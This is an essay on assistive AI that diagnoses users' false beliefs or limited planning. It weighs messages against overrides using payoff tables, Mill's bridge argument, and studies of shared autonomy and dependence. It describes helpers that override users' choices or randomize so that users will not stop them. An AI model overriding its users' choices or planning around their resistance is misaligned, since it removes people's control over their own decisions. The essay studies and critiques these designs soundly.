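An assistant can also take over one part of a task. Reddy and colleagues built a copilot for people landing a small drone while pointing its camera at an object. The pilot saw only the camera's view, which made aiming easy and finding the landing pad hard. The copilot knew where the pad was but not where the pilot wanted to aim. According to Reddy's dissertation, the pilots first turned the camera towards the object and then let the copilot fly to the pad. The four pilots had no reason to object to the copilot's goal, because their instructions included landing on the pad.

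### Where correction stops

Command correction doesn't help F or L at the fork. Both choose A and correctly expect it to yield 2 and end. The program looks for the action whose real result matches that expectation, and finds A. Their errors concern B, so they don't affect what F and L expect from A.

| User | Command | Expected result | Result of command correction | Best route for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
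| M, who doesn't know about the wiring | Button that really leads to A | B | B | B |
| F, who doubts the door | A | A | A | B |
| L, who looks one step ahead | A | A | A | B |
| D, who has a private reason | A | A | A | A |

To get F or L the outcome worth 10, the assistant has to work out what they want, make a new plan using the real dynamics and enough look-ahead, and carry out B. Overriding the user's choice this way would gain F or L 8. But D gives the same command, and would lose 2 if B is worth 0 to D.

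Many robots already infer users' goals and act on them. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) examines a well-known method for users who know what they want but have trouble steering the robot to it. The robot uses the noisy-choice model to treat each joystick movement as evidence about the goal, and helps with the steering. The user gets the result they chose as long as the robot guesses the goal correctly, but if it guesses wrong, its help unintentionally overrides their choice.

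The 2024 analysis shows how this can happen when people change their minds. Suppose each movement towards a box of tissues triples the odds that the user wants the tissues rather than a cup. After ten such movements, the robot favours the tissues by 59,049 to 1. If the user now wants the cup, and each movement towards it is equally strong evidence, it takes another ten movements to return to even odds. After 100 movements it would take 100, so the delay has no upper limit. In open space, the robot also heads for the average position of the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities. If the tissues are 100 centimetres from the cup and have a probability of 0.8, the robot heads for a spot 80 centimetres from the cup, where there is nothing to pick up.

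Users would catch these mistakes sooner if they could see what the robot had inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) points out that they usually can't, so they keep steering even after the robot has understood them. It proposes that the robot move in a way that reveals its guess. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), people used a joystick to work with a robot on shelving and sorting tasks. Feedback about the robot's inferred goal significantly increased the share of time that this goal matched the person's actual goal. It also made the robot's guess switch less often during a task.

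People may dislike an assistant's help even when it improves their results. A 2025 review, *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, notes that giving an assistant too little autonomy leaves the user with a lot of work, while giving it too much can erode the user's sense of control. In *Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants* (2024), 20 people tried to balance a virtual pendulum with poor information about which way was up. The assistants trained by reinforcement learning were more effective, but people trusted and liked them less. Those assistants only gave cues, and one that moved the pendulum against the person's wishes could well meet more resistance.

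### A helper that plans for resistance

Users often have a way to resist, such as grabbing the steering wheel. Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-View Decision Processes*, study a helper that plans with this in mind. The helper and the person want the same thing, but only the helper has the right dynamics. The helper normally acts, and the person can take over at a cost, which represents the effort of doing so. Before they start, the helper commits to a policy, a rule for how it will act in each situation. The person then responds in whatever way looks best under their own internal model. The helper therefore chooses

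the policy π that maximises U_real(π, r(π)), where r(π) is the response that maximises U_user(π, r).

U_real is the total reward under the real dynamics, and U_user is the total under the person's internal model.

Suppose taking over at the fork lowers F's payoff by 0.5, and F has to decide whether to take over before seeing which route the helper takes. If F takes over and chooses A, F's payoff is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

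| The helper's policy | F's estimate if F lets it act | F's response | Real average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take A | 2 | Lets it act | 2 |
| Always take B | 1 | Takes over and chooses A | 1.5 |
| Take B 49% of the time and A otherwise | 1.51 | Lets it act | 5.92 |

A helper that always heads for the best route leaves F worse off than no helper at all, because F takes a penalty to stop it. If the helper allows for F's error, it can take B nearly half the time without F stopping it, and each trip through the door gives F a chance to see that it opens.

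Dimitrakakis and colleagues found the same pattern in two simulations of 100 steps. In one, a person and a program shared control of a car on a highway where faster lanes carried more risk. The person overestimated the chance of an accident, by a factor of 25 in some tests, and wanted to drive in a slower lane than was best. Helpers that knew about this error did better than the person's plan, and considerably better than a helper that assumed the person judged the risk correctly. When the penalty for overriding the helper was small, the helper that made this assumption did worse than the person's plan, because the person kept overriding it and incurring the penalty. Helpers that could randomize their choices did slightly better than those that couldn't.

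The paper also gives a mathematical limit on how much a naive helper can lose compared with the best possible teamwork:

loss ≤ 2γd / (1 − γ)².

Here d is the largest difference between the two sets of dynamics, summed over the possible next states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step. With the simulations' γ of 0.95, a d of only 0.1 gives a limit of 76, though the total reward can't exceed 20. The limit is informative only when d is below about 0.026, and d is 1.8 for F's belief about the door.

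Reviewers for the 2017 NIPS conference, where the paper appeared, had similar doubts. One couldn't tell whether the limits were non-trivial. Another called the experiments cursory and thought a world with discrete states and actions was very different from real driving.

### Learning how much the user will accept

The helper on the highway knew the person's error in advance. An earlier paper, *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), had reported that a helper could be useful even with an inaccurate picture of the person's beliefs. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, built one that learns about the error, and about the cost of taking over, from the occasions when the person stops it. In their version the person sees each proposed action first, then stops it if

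value of the person's preferred action − value of the proposed action > cost of taking over.

Both values are the person's own. Choosing at random no longer helps at the fork, because F will see when the helper is about to take B.

Their first example is a driver who wants to eat at a vegan restaurant but can't resist a doughnut shop when it is close. The direct route passes the doughnut shop, and a detour that avoids it takes two steps longer. What the helper could achieve depended on how costly it was for the driver to take over:

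- At a cost of 0.2 or less, the driver always took over and stopped for a doughnut.
- Between 0.21 and 0.4, the driver stopped the helper from driving past the shop but accepted the detour.
- Above 0.4, the driver let the helper take the direct route.

In the middle range, the helper first tried the direct route. After the driver took over, it switched to the detour in later rounds.

In another simulation, a person and a helper gathered food and maintained a shelter on a grid. Every move failed 10% of the time, but the person thought that ordinary moves failed 55% of the time and diagonal moves always failed. The 2022 simulations ran for 100 steps, and the helper worked out the person's error in about the first ten. It then did better than the person alone or a helper that ignored the person's views, because it had learned when the person would tolerate a diagonal move. The simulated people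 followed the stopping rule exactly, so real users would probably take longer to diagnose.

Çelikok and colleagues also reversed the roles, giving the person a correct model of the dynamics and the helper a wrong one. A helper that ignored the person did very badly, but one that learned from being stopped ended up doing about as well as the person. The person's ability to take over therefore limits both the harm a mistaken assistant can do and the good a correct one can do.

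The fork shows why making it harder for users to take over from the helper is a poor way to get better results. L values A at 2 and B at 0, so L lets the helper take B only if the penalty for stopping it is at least 2. If B is also worth 0 to D, any penalty high enough to deter L also deters D. The helper would gain 8 for L, but the same penalty would force D through the door.

Sometimes the helper has to change the person's beliefs before it can act on its own. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that collects good rocks and can test them from a distance with a sensor. The helper knows that the sensor is accurate, but the person thinks it is nearly useless. A good reading from far away makes the helper confident that a rock is good but hardly changes the person's mind, and the person may refuse to let the rover pick it up. The helper could repeat the test until the person was convinced,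 though this might take longer than driving to every rock. Explaining why the sensor is reliable could be quicker, if the helper could do that.

All of these helpers share the person's goals. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021) drop the assumption that the helper knows those goals. In their example, a helper can unlock doors in a maze but doesn't know where the person is heading. It unlocks different doors each time, and the paths the person takes reveal more than repeated trips through the same maze would. Kleine Büning et al. prove results for people who respond perfectly and also adapt the method to people who choose noisily.

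The assumption of shared goals matters because a helper that commits first has a lot of power. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) analyses a machine that announces how it will react to each action the person might take. Under certain conditions, the person's best response produces the outcome that is best for the machine's objective, even if that outcome is bad for the person. The same mathematics that lets a helper get F to the 10 would let a company steer F to a different outcome that the company preferred.

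### Mill's bridge

Even an assistant with the right goals and dynamics needs a justification for acting against someone's choice. John Stuart Mill gives the classic one in *On Liberty* (1859). Someone is about to cross a bridge that others know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn them. Mill argues that anyone may seize this person and turn them back without really infringing their liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the person does not want to fall into the river.

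The argument depends on several premises:

1. The bridge is unsafe, and the person stopping the walker knows it.
2. The walker doesn't know it.
3. The walker doesn't want to fall, and would turn back if they knew.
4. There is no time to tell them.
5. Stopping someone from doing what they don't want to do takes away none of their liberty.

Mill takes premise 1 strictly. When harm is possible but not certain, he thinks people should be warned and then decide for themselves whether to take the risk. An assistant's diagnosis is a set of probabilities, so it will often fall short of certainty. Premise 4 fits the lunar lander but not the fork, where the assistant could tell F that the door opens.

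M is the user who most resembles Mill's walker. M is about to get a result that M didn't choose, because of a fact M doesn't know. The argument therefore supports command correction well when there is no time to talk.

Mill's argument gives much less support to overriding F, because F's chosen route does exactly what F expects and F only misses something better. F is like a walker who stays on the bank because they wrongly think a sound bridge is rotten, and the argument doesn't justify carrying that walker across. F does desire the 10 and isn't getting it, but that desire isn't enough to justify overriding F's choice. If it were, anyone who could improve on another person's choice could force the improvement on them and claim to have respected their liberty, and Premise 5 would protect nobody.

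L is a harder case, because L has the fact. A walker might have read the warning sign yesterday and be able to repeat it if asked, but now be walking towards the bridge while thinking about something else. Premise 2 is false here, but this walker doesn't want to fall either. Mill's conclusion rests on what the walker wants, so it is hard to see why having the fact but forgetting to use it should make such a difference. Mill also allows more than a warning for people who are too excited or absorbed to reflect properly, which seems to cover the distracted walker.

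We still have a reason to treat the two walkers differently. If a walker has never heard that the bridge is unsafe, we can't tell from their crossing whether they accept the danger. A walker who has heard may have decided to risk it, perhaps to reach someone on the other side. To justify stopping that walker, we must predict what they would conclude if they thought about it, which is much less certain than judging whether they have seen a sign. We face the same difficulty in telling L from D at the fork.

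Ordinary short planning is also not the kind of absorption Mill has in mind. L may take A every morning after a moment's calm thought. If people lost the right to decide whenever they looked only one step ahead, most people would lose it most of the time.

### Effort and oversight

L may also have a good reason not to think further. In a 2018 article, *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, the economists Benjamin Handel and Joshua Schwartzstein examine why people fail to use available information. Frictions are burdens, such as the effort of searching, switching from one option to another, or paying attention. Mental gaps are distortions in how people see the problem, such as a wrong prior belief or an important feature that doesn't come to mind. Handel and Schwartzstein argue that most studies assume one explanation, though the difference can matter for judging a policy.

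Their distinction doesn't line up with the one between false beliefs and limited computation. F has a mental gap, and so does S, who knows that the door opens but leaves it out of the plan. L could have either. The table gives three reasons why someone might not look past the first step of B, and what they would end up with after costs in each case.

| Why the user takes A | Left alone | Told to look at the second step | Taken to B |
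|---|---|---|---|
| The second step didn't come to mind | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Working out the second step takes effort worth 3 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Changing from the usual route costs 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The person who saves effort isn't necessarily careless. If only one second step in ten hides an extra 8, looking gains 0.8 on average but takes effort worth 3. An override would spare this person the effort, an advantage that Mill's argument leaves out. But an override doesn't remove the loss from changing routes. Someone who faces that loss is right to take A, and forcing them onto B makes them worse off. An assistant that saw only the choice of A and the listed payoffs couldn't tell these people apart.

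### Whether there is an inner chooser

An override for L's benefit assumes that L would choose B after thinking it through. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden challenged this kind of assumption in a 2016 article, *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*. They argue that economists who correct people's choices for mistakes picture a rational chooser inside a fallible human being, and assume that removing the errors would reveal that chooser's true, consistent preferences. Infante and his colleagues see no good psychological reason to believe that such a chooser exists.

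They consider a cafeteria customer who tends to take whatever is displayed most prominently, sometimes cake and sometimes fruit. Even with perfect attention, memory and self-control, the customer might still want different things depending on the display, because a person can feel like eating cake when they see it without having made a mistake in reasoning. There may be no answer to what the customer "really" prefers.

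The fork example has a right answer only because it fixes the rewards at 2 and 10. The doughnut driver is more like the cafeteria customer. Çelikok and colleagues score the drive from the viewpoint of the person who set out for the vegan restaurant, so they count stopping for a doughnut as an error. Outside the doughnut shop, the driver might say they prefer the doughnut, and it isn't obvious which preference the assistant should correct. Calling either one a mistake is a normative assumption, of the kind that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed an assistant can't learn from behaviour alone.

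The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied the same year, in *On the Econ Within*, that correcting for mistakes doesn't require belief in an inner rational agent. We can treat what people would choose with better information and clearer thinking as evidence about what is good for them, without assuming they already have a complete set of hidden preferences. This seems right for many ordinary errors. We don't need a theory of someone's inner self to say that they added up a bill wrongly.

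The assistant can also let the user judge whether the choice was a mistake. If the assistant shows L the second step and L says "I missed that", then L has made a mistake by L's own standards. This answers the objection without appealing to an inner chooser. But it supports advice much more than override, because once L has agreed, L can take B without being forced.

People often don't follow advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested ways of combining people with an AI in an online fact-checking task. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, in large part because they were overconfident in their own judgment. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. In such a task, it can make sense to leave some decisions entirely to the AI. But whether a statement is true doesn't depend on what the fact-checker wants, so no fact-checker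 is in D's position. When a choice concerns the user's own life, they may ignore advice because they are overconfident or because the advice is wrong for them.

Permission given in advance is a firmer basis for overriding someone than a guess about what they would have chosen. The driver in Çelikok and colleagues' example had asked the AI for help with eating healthily, and so had some idea of what they were agreeing to. L could likewise tell the assistant to take B whenever it finds a much better reward on the second step, and D could decline to give that permission.

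Even so, the driver who wants a doughnut now is the same person who asked for help this morning, and may have changed their mind for a good reason. Çelikok and colleagues set a design rule that the assistant must never close off an option completely. It can take the detour, but the driver can always grab the wheel and turn back.

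## Choosing the help when the diagnosis is uncertain

An assistant can seldom be sure whether it is dealing with F, L or D. It can still choose sensibly by working out what each kind of help would do for each user, then averaging the results, weighted by the probabilities in its diagnosis.

### What each kind of help is worth

Let F, L and D also stand for the assistant's probabilities that the user is F, L or D, so that F + L + D = 1. Route A is still worth 2, and B is still worth 10 to F and L, but D's private reason is now strong enough to make B worth −10 to D. The assistant can state the fact ("that door opens") or make a suggestion ("look at what comes after the first step of B"). The suggestion contains no fact about the door, so it helps L but not F. Each message takes up attention worth 1 to the user. For simplicity, assume that F believes the fact, L follows up the suggestion, D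 ignores both, and nobody chooses at random.

| Help | F gets | L gets | D gets | Cost of messages | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fact | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 8F |
| Suggestion | 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 8L |
| Both messages | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 8 − 8D |
| Override | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 10 − 20D |

For the fact alone, for example, the average is 10F + 2L + 2D − 1, which equals 1 + 8F because the three probabilities add up to 1. Any of the five rows can come out best, apart from the suggestion and the fact swapping places when L is the likelier user:

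| F | L | D | Nothing | Fact | Suggestion | Both messages | Override | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 6 | Fact |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 6 | Both messages |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 2 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 8 | Override |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 | −8 | Nothing |

Stating the fact changes the average payoff by 8F − 1, whether or not the assistant also makes the suggestion. An assistant that only sends messages should therefore state the fact whenever F is above one eighth and make the suggestion whenever L is above one eighth, without having to decide which fault is more likely. In "Judging which explanation the evidence supports", the probabilities for a user who went through the second door were 0.82 for L and 0.18 for F. Since 0.18 is above one eighth, the assistant should still mention the door.

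The diagnosis is useful here only because messages take up users' attention. If they didn't, both thresholds would fall to zero and the assistant could send both messages to everybody. Suppose the probabilities of F and L are both 0.4, and the assistant could find out each user's type with certainty. It would send F or L the one useful message, for a payoff of 9, and leave D alone with 2. The average would be 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, compared with 6.4 for sending everybody both messages, and the whole gain of 1.2 would come from sending fewer messages.

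The assistant can get part of this gain by sending one message at a time. It states the fact first and waits to see which way the user turns. F then needs no second message, and the average payoff rises from 8 − 8D to 8 − 8D + F. This works only if the assistant can see the user's choice before it becomes final.

A user who has both faults gains nothing from either message alone but gains 8 from receiving both. An assistant that suspects a user has both faults therefore has more reason to send both messages.

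The cost of 1 is invented, but experimenters can set a real cost. In a puzzle study, *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) gave participants money that shrank by one cent a second, and each intervention by the AI took another five cents. An intervention left participants with more money only if it saved them more than five seconds.

### When an override is worth the risk

An override does no more for F and L than the two messages do. It saves 2 in attention but leaves D with −10 instead of 2. It is better than sending both messages when 10 − 20D is greater than 8 − 8D, that is, when D is below one sixth.

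This leaves out the harm of losing control. If being overridden makes every user worse off by c, the threshold falls to (2 − c)/12. At c = 1 it is one twelfth, and at c = 2 overriding is never better. The threshold also depends on how bad B is for D, the number the assistant is least likely to know. If B were worth −100 to D, the assistant would have to be about 98% sure that the user wasn't D, even if losing control did no harm.

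The case for overriding is stronger when there is no time to speak, because the only alternative is to do nothing. Overriding is then better if the probability of D is below 0.4. The case is also stronger if users often ignore good messages, but only up to a point, because D ignores them too. Suppose the probability of D starts at 0.2, and F and L each act on the messages half the time. A user who hears both messages and still takes A is D with a probability of one third. An override would then average 3.3, which is better than 2 unless losing control subtracts more than 1.3. The assistant should take a refusal more seriously when people reliably respond to good advice. If F and L act on the messages nine times in ten, the probability of D after a refusal rises to 0.71, and an override would average −4.3.

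Chess lets researchers study overrides without much worry about D, because nearly everyone wants to win. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, let an assistant replace a limited number of a player's moves. They trained a network on 256 million positions to predict how players of each rating move and how their games turn out. The benefit of replacing a move is

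Δ(s, a) = Q_human(s, a) − V_human(s),

where V_human is the result the player can expect from position s without help, and Q_human is the result if the assistant plays a and the player carries on alone. The assistant saves its interventions for the positions where Δ is largest. It often passes over the move a chess engine would pick, since that move may lead to a position the player can't handle.

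In 600 games with 20 people, these interventions significantly improved results for weaker and middling players, and did about as well as the engine's moves for strong players. Narayanan and colleagues do not ask why a player goes wrong. Predicting what the player will do next is enough to choose an override, but it would not be enough to choose between messages, since the records contain no games in which someone told the player a missing fact.

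### A user whose memory limit causes false beliefs

Zhu and colleagues' assistant for the forgetful user in the T-shaped maze is the closest working system to this calculation. This user can have both faults, because forgetting the object in the side room can leave them with a false belief about which end to head for. The assistant can correct the belief by reminding the user of what they saw, or it can suggest the next move, which the user can follow without a correct belief. It has access to the maze and the correct end, but it has to infer how fast the user forgets and what they remember at each moment.

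The assistant estimates both the rate and the memory with nested particle filtering, the method described in "Estimating what the user wrongly believes". For each combination of the two, the filter calculates what the user would believe and how likely someone with that belief would be to make the user's last move.

Suppose the filter assigns equal probability to two possible forgetting rates, 0.1 and 0.7. One step after seeing the object, the user turns back towards the side room. Someone who has forgotten does this with a probability of 0.9, and someone who remembers does it with a probability of 0.1. The chance of the move is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 under the lower rate and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 under the higher rate. The assistant can use this one move to learn about both the user's memory in general and what the user needs now. The probability of the higher rate rises from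 0.5 to 0.79, and among the memories the filter holds for that rate, the share in which the user has forgotten rises from 0.70 to 0.95.

In the simulations, the filter started with 11 equally likely rates from 0 to 1. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze, and after 100 steps the average error was 0.0087. An exact calculation would have to consider every possible history of forgetting, and the number of histories grows very rapidly with the number of steps.

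Zhu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to choose between silence, a reminder and a suggested move. It earned a reward when the user reached the right end, and paid a small cost for a reminder and a larger one for a suggested move. It learned to do the following:

- With users who had at most a 0.3 chance of losing a sighting at each step, it rarely spoke.
- With users between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave far more reminders, and more suggested moves as well.
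- With users at 0.9 or above, it relied more on telling them directly which way to go, because they were likely to forget a reminder at once.

It also learned to speak late in each trip, just before the turn, when a reminder has the least time to fade.

All of these users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the rules for how they respond. The users always believe a reminder, but they follow a suggested move only when they are unsure what to do, so a user who is confidently wrong ignores it. Real people may also doubt a reminder, as the participants who watched the coloured balls did. Every simulated user also wants to reach the matching object, so the assistant never encounters D. The assistant's choices are good evidence that it can learn to match its help to a memory limit when the user behaves as it expects. But the paper doesn't compare users' success with what they would achieve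 under a simpler rule, such as reminding everybody before the turn, so we can't tell how much the matching helps.

### Warning before it is too late

The payoffs at the fork are based on the assistant speaking before the user commits to a route. In practice, the assistant becomes surer of its diagnosis as it watches, and by the time it is sure, its help may be useless. Caglar and Sreedharan (2024), in *HELP! Providing Proactive Support in the Presence of Knowledge Asymmetrys*, give the example of a person who wants to switch on either of two ovens and doesn't know that oil has spilled in front of the one on the right. A one-way door leads to that side of the kitchen. The assistant becomes confident that the person is heading for the oil only when they walk through the door. A warning at that point prevents a fall but leaves the person unable to reach the safe oven.

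Their alternative is to compare the cost of speaking now with the expected cost of staying silent for one more step. In simplified form, the assistant warns if

P × [q × cost of failure + (1 − q) × cost of a warning] > cost of a warning.

Let P be the probability that the person is following a plan that will fail, and q the probability that the next step on such a plan makes the failure irreversible. Suppose a warning carries a penalty of 1, a failure carries a penalty of 10, and P is 0.3. If the assistant waits and the plan is a failing one, the result is either an irreversible failure or a later warning. Far from the door, q is 0, so the expected penalty for waiting is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. This is less than the penalty for warning now, so the assistant stays silent. At the door, if q is 0.5, the expected penalty for waiting rises to 0.3 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.65, so the assistant speaks,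 even though the person's plan will probably work.

Caglar and Sreedharan tested this on simulated users in four standard planning problems, such as moving passengers by lift. An assistant that waited until failure was more likely than not spoke too late in 72% to 96% of cases, depending on the problem, when it used the more exact of two planning programs. The assistant that weighed the downsides of its options was never too late.

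An assistant could get the same perfect record by warning everyone at the start, and the researchers don't report how often this one warned people who would have been fine. The printed formula also doesn't explain why the cost-weighing assistant spoke so much earlier than the other one. In the tests, a failure cost only twice as much as a warning, so the formula can't call for a warning until failure is more likely than not, which is when the other assistant speaks too.

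Waiting can make the message shorter. As the assistant sees more of what the person does, it can rule out some of the plans they might be following and leave out facts that matter only to those plans. In two of the three problems where Caglar and Sreedharan measured this, the smallest sufficient correction shrank as the person continued.

The right moment to help therefore depends on whether the user can recover from the mistake. The robot that Zhang and colleagues tested can wait until David fails to find his apple, because the apple will still be there. At the fork, taking A ends the task, so the assistant has to speak before F takes it.

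### Holding back so that users keep listening

A needless message may cost more than the moment it takes to read, because it can teach the user to ignore the next one. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model this with a number θ, the probability that the user follows the assistant's advice. Advice that the user didn't need lowers it to

θ × (1 − η).

θ rises to θ + (1 − θ) × η when advice prevents a mistake or when the user makes a mistake without following advice. With η = 0.3, five needless messages in a row reduce θ from 1 to 0.17.

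In their main illustration, a simulated user alternates between 20 familiar decisions, which they always get right alone, and 20 unfamiliar ones, which they get right 30% of the time. An assistant that always advises uses up the user's patience on the familiar decisions, so the user ignores it on the unfamiliar ones. The user gets 85% of decisions right with this assistant and 77% with none. With an assistant that plans ahead and stays silent on familiar decisions, the user gets 91% right.

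The advantage was smaller in the wider set of simulations. With the same settings but randomly timed switches between familiar and unfamiliar decisions, planned silence scored 86.6% and constant advice 83.6%. When the user got only 70% or 80% of the familiar decisions right, the best plan was to advise every time. The model also assumes that people can tell whether they would have been right without help, and Steyvers and Mayer haven't tested it on anyone.

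Their rule can replace the invented penalty for a message at the fork with a calculated one. Suppose the user currently follows all advice, will need help worth 8 once more, and becomes 30% less likely to follow it after a needless message. A needless message reduces the expected benefit of that later help by 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, while a useful one doesn't reduce it. Stating the fact is worthwhile if 8F is greater than 2.4 × (1 − F), so the threshold for F rises from one eighth to 0.23. An assistant that expects to help the same user often should require stronger evidence before it speaks.

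Staying silent also has a downside if users have come to expect help. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a language model determined when to offer support. One participant relaxed during a block of questions because the AI "would help me anyway", and kept waiting for help in another block where it came less often. If a wrong diagnosis keeps the assistant silent, a user who takes silence to mean that all is well would be worse off than with no assistant.

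### Learning or coming to depend on the assistant

Over ten forks, F needs to be told the fact only once, but L may need a suggestion every time. Both gain 8 at each fork, and each message subtracts 1, so F's total is 79 and L's is 70 if L needs all ten suggestions. Teaching L to look ahead would be worth up to 10 in extra effort, provided that L keeps the habit. Regular suggestions could instead make L less willing to search.

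*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this risk with fraction problems. Some participants could ask GPT-5, which had the solution to each problem in its prompt, and others worked alone. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped more of them. But the exclusion rules had probably removed more weak solvers from the group without AI. A second experiment with 585 people screened everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

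How people used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Those who said they mostly asked it for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. The groups had done equally well beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so Liu and colleagues can't say that asking for hints kept anyone from doing worse.

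*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) instead varied how many points people lost for requesting help. In the study, 124 people put six objects in order using logical clues, first alone, then with or without an AI that would reveal one object's place per request, then alone again. Between the first and last phases, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 for those without AI, by 1.66 for those who lost 0.18 points per request, and by 1.32 for those who lost 0.1. The evidence for these differences is weak. Final accuracy was about the same in all three groups, but people who had lost 0.1 points per request took 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had no AI.

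The clearer pattern was that people who worked longer on a puzzle before asking for help improved more. The number of requests made no difference once Wu and colleagues accounted for that time. People also did better with the AI than they did without it, so an assistant that estimated L's planning budget from choices it had helped with would overestimate that budget.

A larger trial found a bigger benefit and a bigger loss. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but they did 17% worse than other students in a later exam without GPT-4. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) adds that a version designed to guide students through the work largely avoided the loss. It also cites a 2024 study by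 Karny and colleagues that found no later loss and no lasting benefit, so dependence isn't inevitable.

Pure delegation is easy to recognise. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes someone playing the board game Othello whose first message to the assistant was "where?!" and whose next four were all "now?". This player did well with the assistant and badly without it. If L used the assistant this way at the fork, L would collect the 10 every morning and never look at the second step.

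Other kinds of help leave the search to the user. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022) gave people automatically generated instructions on how to plan, and their score for far-sighted planning in a mortgage-choice task rose from 50.8% to 83.3%. *Smart Help*, by Cao, Wang and colleagues, proposes that a household robot estimate which parts of a job a person can manage and do only the parts they can't. The paper tested this on simulated people with physical limits, such as a low maximum reach, but the same division would suit L, who needs help with only one step of the planning.

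The best time to help may also depend on the cause of the mistake. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) reports an experiment in which early access to a language model improved critical thinking when people were short of time but could harm it when they had enough. If L takes A because there are only seconds to choose, early help supplies planning that L couldn't have done, but if L has an hour, it may replace planning that L would have done.

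### How to test such an assistant

An experiment could test the predictions in the payoff table. The fact should help people with a false belief and do little for people who can't plan far enough, while the suggestion should do the reverse. Researchers would have to create each cause in a separate group of participants and give each kind of help to some people in each group. No published experiment with people appears to have done all of this, but several have done part of it.

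The closest study is *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), in which 114 people had to watch 24 changing numbers for four drones and click on any that became critical. A briefing before each scene covered either 75% or 30% of the coming problems. One voice assistant announced every problem in full, in order, until it ran out of speaking time. The other shortened its alerts where the briefing had prepared the person ("battery low", without naming the drone) and used the time saved to announce problems they didn't know about.

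After a poor briefing, people caught 86.0% of problems with the adaptive assistant and 74.5% with the other. After a good briefing, they caught 85.7% and 82.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence that fitting help to what people know helps the least informed people most. But the experiment varied only one cause of mistakes, missing information, and the adaptive assistant worked from the briefing, so it didn't have to diagnose anyone from their behaviour. The assistants also differed in what they mentioned, when they mentioned it and how fully they explained it, and Das and colleagues can't say which of these differences produced the gain.

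In *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019) compared two kinds of help for older Americans making a real choice of prescription drug insurance. People saw either personalised facts about each plan or the same facts with a score and three recommended plans. The program calculated the score from the facts on the screen, so the score added no information about the plans. Facts with recommendations raised the share of people who switched plans by 10 percentage points, or 36%, compared with people who got neither. Facts alone had a somewhat smaller effect.

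The recommendation resembles computed advice, but Bundorf and colleagues conclude that it also changed how much people thought each feature should matter to them. That is a risk for someone like D, whose own priorities may be sound. Bundorf and colleagues also found that the people they predicted would respond most to the help were the least likely to sign up, so an assistant that waits for users to ask could miss the ones it would affect most.

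A full test could use the fork. The researchers would tell some participants something false about the door, put others under time pressure, promise others a private bonus for avoiding B, and leave the rest alone. Within each group, each person would get either no help, the fact, the suggestion, both, or an override. With 30 people in each of the 20 combinations, the experiment would need 600 participants, fewer than Liu and colleagues recruited for their second experiment. Time pressure may also stop people from reading the help, so the researchers would have to check that everyone had read and understood it.

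Researchers should then compare the assistant that diagnoses with one that sends both messages to everyone. Doing better than no help is easy and is little evidence that the diagnosis is useful. The assistant gains little by distinguishing false beliefs (F) from limited computation (L) if the fact helps hurried people as much as misinformed ones, or if sending both messages works just as well once researchers subtract the time people spend reading.

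The test includes people with no fault so that it can count false alarms separately. Hiranaka and colleagues counted unneeded tips by surveying the players after the game. The test should also score overrides of people like D separately, because an average can hide them. When the probability of D is 0.1, overriding has the highest average payoff in the table, even though it lowers the payoff for one user in ten from 2 to −10.

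Finally, the researchers should remove the assistant and test everyone again, preferably a week later. Retesting people on the old fork would show whether they remember the right route. Testing them on a new door of the same make would show whether F's belief has changed, and a new two-step route without a door would show whether L has started to look ahead. Asking people what they now believe about the door would also help. In the drone experiment, the adaptive assistant improved people's actions during a scene, but their answers afterwards were no more accurate overall.
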